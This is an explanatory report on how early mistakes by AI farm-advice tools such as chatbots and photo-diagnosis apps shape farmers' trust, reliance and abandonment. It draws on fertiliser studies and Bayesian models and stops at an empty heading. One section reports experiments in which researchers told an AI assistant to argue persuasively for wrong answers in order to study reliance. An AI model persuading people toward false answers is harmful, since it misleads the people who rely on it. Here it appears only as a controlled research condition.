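# How Early Failures of AI Advice Affect Later Reliance: Evidence from Farming

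## AI advice on farms and what counts as appropriate reliance

An AI advisory tool is software that uses artificial intelligence to recommend an action or predict an outcome, and leaves the decision to the user. On farms, these tools answer questions about crops and livestock, identify diseases from photos of leaves, and forecast rain. The user, or operator, is usually a farmer without technical training in AI or agronomy. All of these tools are sometimes wrong. A farmer may see the first mistake in the first week or only after a year of good answers, and the timing could plausibly affect whether and how the farmer uses the tool afterward.

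The tools have spread partly because extension workers, the public, charitable or private advisers who bring agricultural knowledge to farmers, are scarce. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) reports about one public extension worker per 1,150 farmers in India and one per 5,000 in Kenya. Input dealers, who sell seed, fertiliser and pesticide, provide some of the missing advice, though their sales depend on what they recommend. Extension workers, dealers and lead farmers (experienced growers who pass on advice to neighbours) can also act as intermediaries between the tool and the farmer.

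### What the tools do and how many people use them

FarmerChat is a chatbot from the nonprofit Digital Green. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version. A farmer typed a question, recorded a voice note or sent a picture through WhatsApp or Telegram. The software searched a library of vetted documents (training manuals, crop guides, tables of banned chemicals) for relevant passages. A language model then wrote an answer from those passages and the system's data on the farmer's crop, location and weather. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The farmer could read the answer or hear it as a voice note, and rate it with a thumbs up or down.

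Digital Green's *Local Knowledge for Farmers at Scale* reports that by June 2026 FarmerChat had reached more than 1.6 million farmers in six countries and given more than 8 million answers in 16 languages, or about five answers per farmer. Some farmers surely use it much more than that, but for a great many, their early experience with the tool must be nearly all they have.

Indian governments run their own chatbots. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes MahaVISTAAR, a chatbot from the state of Maharashtra that takes questions by voice or text and gives a short answer for the farmer's village or district, with its source. The chatbot passed 3 million downloads within a few months. The national government launched Bharat-VISTAAR in February 2026, and farmers can reach it by app, website, voice chatbot or telephone helpline. By July, it had served over 300,000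 farmers and handled more than 7.2 million queries, according to the Press Information Bureau's *The New Era of Indian Agriculture and Allied Sectors* (2026). The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports that a WhatsApp service called Virtual Agronomist covers more than 350,000 plots in seven African countries.

Photo diagnosis is a separate business. The largest app is probably Plantix, whose operator reports 40 million downloads, 8 million active users a year and 200,000 farmers a week. The farmer photographs a sick plant and gets a diagnosis within seconds. The app is free for farmers, and part of the money comes from companies that pay to have their product appear when the farmer gets a diagnosis. Extension workers use diagnostic software too. More than 10,000 of them use India's National Pest Surveillance System, which covers 73 crops and 436 pests.

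Forecasts reach the most people, since they can arrive by text message without anyone asking. AI monsoon forecasts went to 38.8 million Indian farmers in 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau. *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (IndiAgri, 2026) reports that AI-based weather advisories of all kinds had reached about 52.8 million farmers by July 2026, and that the government told parliament it had made no comprehensive assessment of what its AI tools do for farming.

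All these figures measure reach, which is a poor guide to use. Plantix has five downloads for every person active in a given year. The number in the title of *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture*, from the Indian government's policy institute, NITI Aayog, is more than 400 times the number of farmers served. 60 Decibels' *Lean Data Insights For Digital Green* (2025), a survey of 450 Kenyan FarmerChat users, warns that registrations and downloads do not reflect what farmers experience.

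Estimates of AI use among American farmers depend on how the question is worded. AgWired's *MorganMyers Surveys AI Use on the Farm* (2026) reports that 75% of farmers and ranchers in a 2026 survey by the marketing firm MorganMyers had used tools like ChatGPT or Gemini to support their operations. When the software company Bushel asked whether farmers were using AI tools on their farm today, 14% said yes, according to Farming Portal's *2026 State of the Farm Report Examines Early AI Use*. Among the larger farms in that group, half used AI for business or financial analysis and only a quarter for yield prediction or agronomy. Much of American farmers' AI use is therefore office work, in which mistakes do not destroy crops.

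### Trust and reliance

Trust is the operator's belief or attitude about how dependable the tool is, and reliance is acting on its advice. The two often go together, but either can occur without the other, so measuring one does not measure the other.

Kiowa County Press' *Survey shows farmers split on AI use in the fields* reports that 48% of respondents to the MorganMyers survey used AI tools weekly or more often, while 24% fully or somewhat trusted the recommendations for their farming business. Even if everyone who trusted the recommendations was a weekly user, at least half of the weekly users did not trust them. AgWired applies the weekly figure only to people who had used AI at all, which would lower it to roughly 36% of respondents, still well above 24%. Weekly use is not quite reliance, since a farmer can ask a question and disregard the answer, so the survey shows only that low trust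 does not keep people from using the tools.

Pethe describes the opposite case. A Kenyan farmer asks a chatbot in Kikuyu about her maize and sends a photograph. The chatbot identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that ruins maize, and recommends a chemical spray. She may well believe the advice, but she cannot afford the spray. A record of her behaviour would show that she received advice and did not follow it, and a neighbour who thought the chatbot was useless would have the same record.

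Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is better than the operator's own judgement and rejecting it when it is worse. Over-reliance is following advice that the operator should have rejected or checked, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring advice that would have helped. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review research on how reliance is measured. They use a slightly different test of appropriate reliance, based on whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. From 729 search results, they kept only 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics. Twenty of those studied novices, and the most common settings were education, business and leisure.

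Operators' own statistics rarely show whether reliance is appropriate. Digital Green reports that 70% of active FarmerChat users apply advice within 30 days. This measures reliance, but nobody can say whether 70% is too low or too high without knowing how much of the advice was right for those farms. Singh and colleagues had earlier found that the chatbot successfully answered over 75% of queries, but those answers could still have been wrong.

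### Following all, none or some of the advice

Suppose a tool gives a farmer 100 yes-or-no recommendations on whether to spray, and 80 are right. A farmer who follows them all makes 80 right decisions and 20 wrong ones. If the farmer ignores the tool instead, he or she isn't misled by its 20 wrong recommendations, but the number of right decisions then depends on how good the farmer's own judgment is.

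Take a farmer whose own judgement is right 60 times in 100, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. On average the 100 cases then divide up like this:

- in 48, the farmer and the tool are both right;
- in 32, only the tool is right;
- in 12, only the farmer is right;
- in 8, both are wrong.

Ignoring the tool gives 60 right decisions (48 + 12), and always following it gives 80 (48 + 32). If the farmer could pick the right answer every time the two disagreed, the total would be 92. In the last 8 cases, the farmer and the tool agree on the wrong answer, so no disagreement prompts the farmer to look again. Only an outside check, such as digging up a plant or asking an extension worker, would catch these errors.

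Now give the same tool to an expert grower who is right 90 times in 100.

| Farmer's own accuracy | Ignores the tool | Follows everything | Sides with whichever is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in 100 | 60 | 80 | 92 |
| 90 in 100 | 90 | 80 | 98 |

The expert would make ten fewer good decisions by following all of the tool's advice, so dropping the tool is a sensible second-best option. The first farmer would make twenty fewer by dropping it. So when a farmer stops using an 80%-accurate tool, that does not necessarily mean the farmer relies on it too little. To judge that, we need to know what the farmer would have done without the tool, which few studies measure.

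Choosing when to overrule the tool is also hard. The first farmer disagrees with the tool 44 times, and the tool is right in 32 of those cases. Always following the tool gives 80 correct decisions. If the farmer overrules it ten times and is right in six, the total rises to 82, but if the farmer is right in only four, it falls to 78. With yes-or-no decisions, overruling the tool helps only when more than half of the overrulings are correct.

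Raees and Papangelis would not call it appropriate reliance when a user follows an accurate tool in everything, because the user is merely complying, without judging which advice is good. That definition is reasonable, but it is less helpful as advice to a farmer who cannot tell the 20 bad recommendations from the 80 good ones, since following all of them may be that farmer's best option. The case for more checking depends on whether the farmer can check, and on how much effort or money checking takes.

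Counting right and wrong decisions also treats all errors as equal, and on a farm they seldom are. A false alarm is a prediction of an event that does not happen, as when the tool warns of blight and the farmer sprays, but no blight comes. A missed event is one the tool does not predict. Consider two tools that each make 20 errors in 100 predictions, so both are 80% accurate. The first makes only false alarms and the second only misses outbreaks. If an unnecessary spray costs one unit of money and an untreated outbreak costs ten, the first tool's errors cost 20 units and the second's cost 200. A farmer who tolerates the first tool and abandons the second is therefore being consistent.

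Calibration is how closely the operator's estimate of the tool's accuracy matches its actual accuracy. A farmer who believes that this tool is right about 80 times in 100 is well calibrated, but may still not know which 20 recommendations to reject. Early experience is an unreliable basis for calibration. If every recommendation has the same independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that the first three are all right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Of 1,000 farmers, about 512 will see three correct recommendations and about 488 will see at least one error. If the farmers who saw an error stop using the tool and the others stop checking its advice, the difference in their behavior will be due to chance, because both groups have the same tool.

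### Two ways of giving up a technology

Disadoption, also called abandonment or discontinuance, means giving up a technology after adopting it. The sociologist Everett Rogers distinguished two forms: replacement discontinuance, in which the user drops one innovation for another, and disenchantment discontinuance, in which the user rejects an innovation out of dissatisfaction with its performance. *An Empirically Derived Conceptual Framework to Assess Dis-Adoption of Conservation Agriculture* (Chinseu, Stringer and Dougill, 2019) starts from this distinction.

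Early errors are relevant mainly to disenchantment. A farmer who leaves FarmerChat after one bad diagnosis and goes back to guessing may have lost a lot, whereas one who leaves for a better chatbot has lost nothing and may have shown good judgement. Both look the same in a usage log because the questions stop. A farmer who has harvested and has nothing to ask until the next planting may look the same too. Telling these cases apart generally requires going back and asking the farmers.

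Chinseu and colleagues surveyed 300 smallholders in Malawi about conservation agriculture, a package of reduced ploughing, soil cover and mixed cropping. They remark that research has largely neglected disadoption. They chose only farmers with at least two years' practice, because that is Malawi's official definition of adoption. This is an important limitation for studying early failures, since it excluded anyone who tried the method for one season and quit. Under a similar rule, a farmer who asked a chatbot three questions and then deleted it would not count as having adopted it.

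### How far farm evidence carries over to AI

Unlike most experiments with AI, farm studies follow decisions with real stakes, since a bad one can cost a family its income for the year. Farmers also face the same choice every season, so researchers can see whether those who gave up on advice return to it. The records cover decades of seeds, soil practices, forecasts and computerised advice, whereas chatbots have been giving farm advice at scale for only a few years. A laboratory session with novices may last only an hour, which is long enough to see how people react to an error but too short to see whether they keep avoiding the advice.

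The fit is imperfect, mostly because a chatbot can change between versions, whereas a seed variety stays the same from year to year. The variety's yields vary with the rain, but each season still adds to what the farmer knows about it. Digital Green has already released FarmerChat 2.0, which Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users* describes as "significantly upgraded". A farmer who left because of a mistake by the old version may be avoiding a fault that no longer exists, and a farmer who learned to trust the old version has no guarantee that the new one is as reliable.

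A chatbot's accuracy can also vary by question. It may give good advice on coffee but poor advice on goats, or be reliable in general but wrong about one district's soil. Much depends on how the developers built it. Chigozie-Okwum, Jauhar and Jones-Garcia (2026), in *Two forms of critical AI literacy and why they matter*, contrast an existing chatbot added to an extension app with one built from the start on local soil data, climate patterns and indigenous knowledge, and argue that farmers need to understand the limits of both. The two could look much alike to a farmer. One wrong answer about goats is weak evidence about the chatbot's advice on coffee, but a farmer who thinks of it as a single adviser, like a person, may well treat the error as evidence against all its advice.

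Farmers might forgive software more readily than seed because they expect updates, or less readily because they can blame the weather for a failed season but not for a wrong answer on a screen. Farm evidence can therefore suggest what to expect with AI tools, but experiments with AI have to confirm it.

The first question to test is whether early errors cause lasting abandonment. If they do, farmers who meet an error early should stay away longer than farmers who meet the same error late, even when the tool is good enough to deserve another try. A dip in use after a mistake is not enough to show this. The second question is whether early successes cause over-reliance, so that farmers with a lucky start later accept bad advice they would otherwise have caught. The third is whether extension workers, dealers and neighbours can correct either problem or merely pass on their own mistakes.

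## Whether a farmer can tell that advice was wrong

An error changes how a farmer uses a tool only if the farmer notices that something went wrong and blames the tool for it. A farmer who blames the rain instead has no reason to rely on the tool less. A farmer can also blame the tool for a loss that the rain caused, in which case good advice lowers the farmer's trust in the tool as much as bad advice would have.

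### Sudden failures and small losses

Suppose a chatbot recommends a herbicide that kills the crop along with the weeds. The plants wilt overnight, but only where the farmer sprayed. Few other causes fit that pattern, so the farmer will probably suspect the herbicide and remember that the chatbot recommended it. AI advice led to a similar sudden loss for a sesame grower in Chuzhou, China. But a farmer who suspects the herbicide may still blame something other than the advice, such as the dealer who sold the bottle or a mistake in mixing the dose.

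Suppose the chatbot recommends too little fertiliser, which reduces the yield by 5%. A field that would have given 2,000 kg of maize gives 1,900 kg. The farmer learns the total months later, after rain, pests and weeding have also affected it, and never sees the 2,000 kg that the right rate would have produced.

Farmers who follow advice about prevention may not be able to tell when it was wrong. If a tool warns of blight, the farmer sprays and no blight comes, the farmer can't know whether the warning was a false alarm or the spray worked, unless a strip was left unsprayed. A farmer who ignores the warning finds out whether blight comes without the spray. So the farmers who follow a tool most faithfully see the least evidence of its false alarms. Missed events are easier to spot, because the disease spreads through a field that the tool had classified as healthy.

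Whether a farmer notices bad advice also depends on what the farmer keeps track of. Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) found that seaweed farmers did not pay attention to the size of the pods, the cuttings they plant. The researchers argue that even very experienced people can keep making the same mistake because they overlook important information they already have. Similarly, a farmer who never weighs the harvest from each field separately may not notice that a tool gives good advice for one field and bad advice for another.

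### How many plots it takes to see a 5% loss

How much evidence would it take to detect the bad fertiliser rate? Imagine one group of plots that gets the recommended rate and another that gets the right one. The standard formula for the number of plots in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30 ÷ 5)² = 2 × 7.84 × 36 ≈ 564

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists (80% power). The last term is the ratio of the noise to the loss. The standard deviation of yields from plot to plot is 30% of the average, which is six times the 5% loss. Because that ratio is squared, a loss half as big takes four times as many plots to detect.

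The calculation assumes that the plots vary independently, that both groups have the same spread, and that the true loss is exactly 5%. Plots are rarely independent, since neighbouring plots share droughts. If all the plots with the recommended rate were in one village and all the others in another, even 564 in each might not be enough to detect the loss.

The 30% figure is realistic but may be too low. For *Lemon Technologies and Adoption* (2017), Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues grew maize on research stations in Uganda. On plots with ordinary seed and no fertiliser, the standard deviation was 29% of the average yield, even though trained staff managed all the plots in the same way. They estimated that it was 26% to 55% on Ugandan farms, depending on the year, using national survey data. At 55%, each group would need about 1,900 plots.

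Pairing reduces the number. The farmer splits a field in two, tosses a coin, and uses the recommended rate on one half and the usual rate on the other. Both halves get the same rain and much the same soil, so these largely cancel out in the comparison. How much this helps depends on the correlation between the halves, meaning how closely their yields rise and fall together. The number of pairs is 564 × (1 − correlation). The correlations in this table are illustrative:

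| Yield loss | Independent plots, per group | Pairs, correlation 0.5 | Pairs, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 564 | 282 | 113 |
| 10% | 141 | 71 | 28 |
| 20% | 35 | 18 | 7 |

A farmer with one split field and two seasons a year would need more than 50 years to collect 113 pairs. A developer with thousands of users could collect them in one season, if enough users agreed to split a field and report both harvests.

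Farmers can change their minds on weaker evidence than a researcher would require, but they will then often be acting on noise. With a 5% loss and a correlation of 0.8, the half with the worse rate would still give the larger harvest about 40% of the time, making the bad advice look like the better choice. With two unrelated plots, this would happen about 45% of the time.

### Blaming good fertiliser for a bad harvest

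Fertiliser is a useful test of how well farmers judge something from their harvests, because a laboratory can check whether they are right. Urea, a common fertiliser, should contain 46% nitrogen by weight. Farmers can't see the nitrogen, so they have to judge the product by how their crops grow, much as they have to judge a recommended application rate.

Farmers in the Morogoro region of Tanzania misjudge the quality of fertiliser. They repeatedly told the economist Hope Michelson that they did not buy it because they thought it was fake or bad, according to the University of Illinois' *Tanzania farmers distrust fertilizer quality, are less willing to pay for it*. In *Misperceived quality*, Michelson, Fairbairn and colleagues (2020) tested fertiliser bought from the region's sellers and found that its nutrient content met industry standards, with only two of about 300 urea samples falling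 short.

Norton (2020), in *Ambiguity and Credence Quality*, measured how much this distrust lowers what farmers will pay for fertiliser. Norton interviewed 348 maize farmers in 18 villages near Morogoro Town. On average, they thought that 66% of the fertiliser in their local market was good. They then bid real money for three one-kilogram bags of urea. They offered about 1,150 Tanzanian shillings for urea described as local and 1,690, or 46% more, for urea described as laboratory-tested. All three bags held the same tested, pure urea. Farmers who believed that all their local fertiliser was good offered almost no premium for the bag described as tested.

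One source of the false beliefs is misattribution, which means crediting or blaming the wrong cause for an outcome. According to CEPR, a network of economists, farmers blame bad fertiliser for poor harvests that have other causes, such as late rain, applying the fertiliser wrongly, or using the wrong type for the soil. An officer at Tanzania's fertiliser regulator told Norton about tobacco farmers who complained that a blended fertiliser was fake after their plants turned yellow and stunted. The officer travelled there and tested the fertiliser, and it was pure. Fertiliser companies and dealers may make this worse by raising expectations. Farmers see the company's demonstration plots, which have the best seed and management, and expect the same yields at home.

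*Misattribution prevents learning* (Hoel, Michelson and colleagues, 2024) models mathematically how farmers learn about fertiliser quality from their harvests. Good fertiliser in a bad year can give the same harvest as bad fertiliser in a good year. When the ranges of outcomes overlap like this, a farmer can mistake bad luck or bad management for bad fertiliser, and in the simulations this hindered learning even after many uses. Hoel and colleagues conclude that fertiliser is a credence good, which is economists' term for a product whose quality buyers can't be sure of even after using it. Advice on how much fertiliser to use is probably a credence good too, for the same reason.

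Misattribution can't be the whole explanation. Only 34% of the farmers in Norton's sample had ever bought fertiliser, so most had no results of their own to misread. They had heard about fertiliser from neighbours, dealers and extension workers, and farmers in Norton's focus groups told stories of others who had bought fakes. Michelson and colleagues found that much of the fertiliser looked degraded, and that farmers seemed to infer wrongly from its appearance that it lacked nutrients. A farmer could distrust an AI tool for similar reasons without having tried it.

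Laboratory results can correct farmers' beliefs about urea when harvests don't. *Restoring Trust* (Michelson, Magomba and Maertens, 2024) reports a randomised trial in the same region, with ten households in each of 148 villages. At the start, 77% of farmers had concerns about the quality of urea. In half of the markets, the researchers gave dealers posters and pamphlets explaining that the urea tested there was good, and held meetings in nearby villages with the same message. The campaign reduced the average level of concern by 30% and raised the share of farmers using urea by 10 percentage points, or about a quarter.

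The trial found no statistically significant change in maize yields. The extra fertiliser may still have raised yields, but an effect would have been hard to detect because only about one household in ten had started using it and yields vary widely. If researchers with data on more than a thousand households could not detect a benefit in the harvest, a single household has little chance of doing so. The farmers changed their minds because a university they trusted gave them the test results.

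### Crediting poor fertiliser for a good harvest

The opposite error gets less attention, perhaps because farmers have little reason to complain after a good harvest. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2022) give the example of a person who visits a theme park in good weather and may overestimate how good the park is. Similarly, a farmer who tries weak fertiliser in a year of excellent rain may decide that it works.

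Bold and colleagues sent mystery shoppers to 129 randomly chosen shops in two of Uganda's main maize-growing regions, where they bought 369 samples of urea. On average the samples contained 31.8% nitrogen instead of 46%, so nearly a third was missing. Only 4% of the samples lacked more than half of their nitrogen. Buyers could tell almost nothing about quality from the price. Hybrid maize seed from 30 shops performed like an equal mix of real hybrid seed and the ordinary seed that farmers save.

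The researchers also asked local farmers how much nitrogen they expected in the urea at the nearest shop. The 295 who answered expected 28.4% on average, close to the laboratory's figure. But individual answers varied widely, even among neighbours who used the same trading centre, and many farmers expected too much or too little.

Bold and colleagues modelled how long it would take a farmer to learn whether urea was profitable if the farmer tried it on a small plot each season and correctly updated their beliefs after each harvest. They counted urea as unprofitable if it lacked more than 17% of its nitrogen. If more than 55% was missing, one harvest gave the farmer strong evidence that the urea was unprofitable. If 42% was missing, it took three harvests, and with urea of average market quality it took more than ten. Good urea was also hard to recognise. In a simulation that used the surveyed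 farmers' initial beliefs and nearly pure urea, only 16% of farmers had strong evidence after five harvests that it was worth buying.

In the model, good luck also misleads some farmers. After five harvests, 12.5% of the simulated farmers were willing to pay the market price for urea. Just under two-thirds of those were wrong, though not careless or biased, because their urea was unprofitable and they had happened to get good yields. Even after 20 harvests, about half of the willing buyers were still buying unprofitable urea. But this is a simulation, and Bold and colleagues did not observe real farmers becoming overconfident after lucky harvests. Their survey provides only a loose check on the model. Of the farmers who used urea in one season, 59.5% used it again in the next, which is roughly consistent with the model.

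The quality of Uganda's fertiliser is also in dispute. Norton cites later tests, by the International Fertilizer Development Center in 2018 and the International Food Policy Research Institute in 2019, which found little or no substandard fertiliser there. The earlier samples may have come from worse shops or a worse period. But if the later tests are more accurate, the Ugandan farmers, like the Tanzanians, were wrong on average and had been blaming good fertiliser. In either case, they had no good way to tell from their own fields.

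### Experiments with an assistant that is always wrong

In experiments with AI, researchers can control how clearly people see the results of advice, which they can't do with farmers using fertiliser. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) reports four experiments on whether people come to rely less on a bad assistant, and whether this depends on being told the right answers.

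Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right ("helpful"), right half the time ("mixed") or always wrong ("unhelpful"). In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Participants with feedback saw the correct answer after every conversation.

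- **Experiment 1** had 123 undergraduates, all with feedback. The last question was one about which the student was unsure.
- **Experiment 2** repeated this with 128 undergraduates and no feedback.
- **Experiment 3** assigned 420 undergraduates at random to get feedback or not, and to talk with the assistant or just read a one-line hint from it. The last question was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant was always arguing for a wrong answer.
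- **Experiment 4** recruited American adults online and compared AI advisers with human ones. Of the 386 people in the final sample, 263 made decisions and the rest played the human advisers. All the decision-makers got feedback.

The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer in the last conversation, according to the adviser's earlier record.

| Experiment | People | Feedback | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
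|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, hint only | 103 | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, hint only | 114 | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, AI adviser | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 3, students relied less on an unhelpful assistant than on a helpful one only if they had seen the correct answers. Those who had seen them followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, students followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time, even though it had been wrong every time. That gap is small enough to be chance. In Experiment 2, the assistant's record made almost no difference.

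The 67% had been right, and on average 95% confident, before they switched to a wrong answer on the assistant's advice. They had learned from feedback to trust an assistant that had been helpful until then, and that trust led them to accept its first error. By the definition of appropriate reliance, most students with the helpful assistant did badly, while those who resisted the unhelpful one did well.

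Students without feedback were more likely to reject the assistant's claims when they were false. During the first four conversations of Experiment 2, when the assistant disagreed with them, they ended up agreeing with it 83% of the time if it was helpful and 53% if it was unhelpful. Afterwards, they also rated the unhelpful assistant as wrong more often. Yet on the last question they followed it as readily as the helpful one. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. A farmer might likewise reject a chatbot's advice about a familiar weed and then accept its next answer about an unfamiliar disease.

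People also began with high trust. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, before the advisers had any record, people sided with the AI in 83% of their disagreements with it and with human advisers in 50%. A good record could add little to their trust in the AI, so they mostly learned by losing trust after errors. This learning was slow even with feedback. In Experiment 1, students rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still took its advice on a question they were unsure about.

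### From students to farmers

When a recommended herbicide kills the crop overnight, the farmer gets prompt, clear feedback, much like that in Experiment 1. A slightly wrong fertiliser rate is closer to Experiment 2. The experiments suggest that farmers will come to rely less on a tool that makes errors like the herbicide recommendation, but may keep following one that makes errors like the fertiliser rate.

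The students in the experiments either saw the correct answer or saw nothing. Most farm feedback lies between these two conditions, and the experiments did not test that kind. A harvest is noisy evidence of whether advice was right, and it can be worse than no evidence because it may lead the farmer to blame good advice. No student could make that mistake, because any feedback they saw was correct.

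The participants also differed from farmers. They were either students, with an average age of about 21, or American adults online. Nobody paid them for correct answers, so they had less reason than a farmer to check the advice. All five conversations took place in a single session.

Reasoning puzzles also differ from a farmer's own fields, which the farmer may know well. Knowledge helped in some cases. When Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments, people who were 90% sure of their answer were about 17 percentage points less likely to accept a false claim than a true one, compared with about one point for people who were 50% sure. But confidence was a poor guide, since 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who described themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade.

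Finally, the researchers told the assistant to defend wrong answers as persuasively as it could. A farm chatbot without that instruction may drop a wrong answer when the farmer objects, which would make its errors less harmful. But a tool that is right 80% of the time gives the farmer far fewer errors to notice than one that is always wrong.

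## How an early error changes belief and use

Suppose a farmer notices a mistake and correctly blames the tool. A simple statistical rule gives how far the farmer's estimate of the tool's accuracy should fall, and whether it should matter if the mistake came first or tenth. People depart from this rule, but it shows how an early error would affect a farmer who weighed all the evidence equally. Any lasting effect beyond that needs another explanation.

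### A rule for updating the estimate

The rule is:

p = (S × p0 + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

- p is the farmer's new estimate of the chance that the tool's next answer will be right.
- p0 is the farmer's estimate before using the tool.
- S is the strength of that first estimate, measured in imaginary past uses. If S is 20, the farmer holds the estimate as firmly as if it came from 20 earlier answers.
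- Successes and failures are the right and wrong answers that the farmer has seen since starting.

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It assumes that every answer has the same chance of being right, independent of the others, and that the starting belief follows a beta distribution.

Suppose two farmers both start at p0 = 0.8 and the tool's first answer to each is wrong. If S = 2, the new estimate is 1.6 ÷ 3, or 0.53. If S = 20, it is 16 ÷ 21, or 0.76. Both farmers have followed the rule, so a steep fall in trust after one error is not necessarily an overreaction. Someone who knows little about a new tool should have a low S. Both farmers need four right answers to get back to 0.8, because they initially expected four right answers for each wrong one.

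Researchers can estimate S with two hypothetical questions. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked people how accurate they would think an AI assistant was if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Under the rule, the gap between the two replies is 1 ÷ (S + 1). Replies of 87% and 53% give an S of about 2, while replies of 81% and 76% give an S of about 20.

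The 240 American adults in this experiment used one simulated assistant for three tasks, in random order, with ten trials each. The assistant was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about pictures. People who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues regard this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the same software did all three and its failures at one could be some evidence about the others. The result suggests that a chatbot's bad advice about goats could lower a farmer's p0 for its advice about coffee.

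The rule counts only answers whose results the farmer sees. Jones and colleagues never told some students the right answers, so those students had no clear successes or failures to count. This may be why they followed a bad assistant as readily as a good one.

### The same results in a different order

The formula gives the same result for a given number of failures, whenever they occur. For one failure and nine successes, the result is (1.6 + 9) ÷ 12, or 0.88, when S = 2, and 0.83 when S = 20.

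The estimates along the way do differ. With S = 2, a failure at the start lowers the estimate by 27 points, from 0.80 to 0.53. Nine successes raise the estimate to 0.96, and a failure after them lowers it by only 8 points, to 0.88. A researcher who measured trust immediately after the error would therefore find that early errors do more damage, even among people who treat all evidence equally. *Weathering Climate Change* (Surendra, Cole and Harigaya, 2025) reports that wrong forecasts discouraged farmers in India 36% less if their early forecasts had been accurate, and the rule alone could produce a difference of that kind. To show that an early error has a lasting effect, researchers have to compare people after they have seen the same results in different orders.

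If the tool is steady and the farmer sees every result and counts them all equally, there should be no difference by then. A lasting difference would need another cause. The table shows how three possible causes would affect a farmer with p0 = 0.8 and S = 2 when one of the first ten answers is wrong.

| How the farmer treats the results | Final estimate if the first answer is wrong | Final estimate if the tenth answer is wrong |
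|---|---|---|
| Counts all ten equally | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Stops using the tool if the estimate falls below 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Counts the first answer three times | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Cuts the weight of all earlier answers by 20% with each new one | 0.92 | 0.78 |

A farmer may also misread later answers because of a first impression, which needs a different model.

### Quitting after the first failure

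A farmer whose own judgement is right 60% of the time might stop using the tool once its estimated accuracy falls below 0.6. With S = 2, a wrong first answer is enough to push the estimate below that level. If the first answer is right and the second wrong, the estimate is 0.65 and the farmer keeps using the tool. If the only wrong answer is the tenth, the estimate stays well above 0.6.

If 1,000 such farmers try a tool that is right 80% of the time, about 200 get a wrong first answer and stop using it immediately. About 70 more stop within the first ten uses, after an unlucky run of wrong answers. The 200 who stopped immediately continue to think the tool is right 53% of the time, because they no longer see answers that could change their estimate. None of them has misread the evidence or given the first answer too much weight.

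Farmers who overestimate a tool keep using it and eventually see that they were wrong, unlike farmers who underestimate it and stop. Suppose the tool is right only half the time. Half of the farmers leave after the first answer, and some of the others think too well of the tool because its early answers happen to be right. As they keep using it, they see it fail, and sooner or later their estimates fall below 0.6 as well.

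The hot stove effect is a persistent bias in which people avoid an option they wrongly believe to be bad and so never get the information that would correct the belief (Rich and Gureckis, 2015, *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*). Denrell and March (2001) named it in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, nor on a cold one. They argue that it can make people look averse to risk or resistant to change when they have only repeated what worked and avoided what didn't. The same may be true of farmers who give up on a chatbot after one bad answer, though an observer could easily attribute this to a dislike of technology.

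Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to people who keep choosing an option they think is inferior, but less often. A farmer who asks the chatbot one question a month instead of ten still gets evidence, but more slowly, so a mistaken low estimate lasts longer than a mistaken high one.

Slower learning protects against the trap, but it also delays the rejection of a bad tool. A farmer with S = 20 would need seven wrong answers in a row at the start before the estimate fell below 0.6, which almost never happens with a tool that is right 80% of the time. If the tool is instead right only half the time, and the farmer's results match that rate exactly, the farmer with S = 20 takes about 40 uses to reach 0.6, compared with about four for the farmer with S = 2. Denrell and March find more generally that whatever makes people less likely to reject a good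 option too soon also makes them more likely to persist with a bad one.

Whether a farmer can correct a mistaken belief about advice depends partly on what they can observe without following it. A farmer who reads a rain forecast can see whether it was right even without acting on it, but one who ignores a recommended fertiliser rate learns nothing about that rate. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* models a decision maker who supervises a machine in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy, and can check the machine's recommendation only after deciding to act. In some conditions, the decision maker never determines whether the machine's judgment is better than their own, and keeps overruling it regularly without ever ignoring it completely. In others, they may wrongly conclude that the machine is better.

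### Incomplete learning

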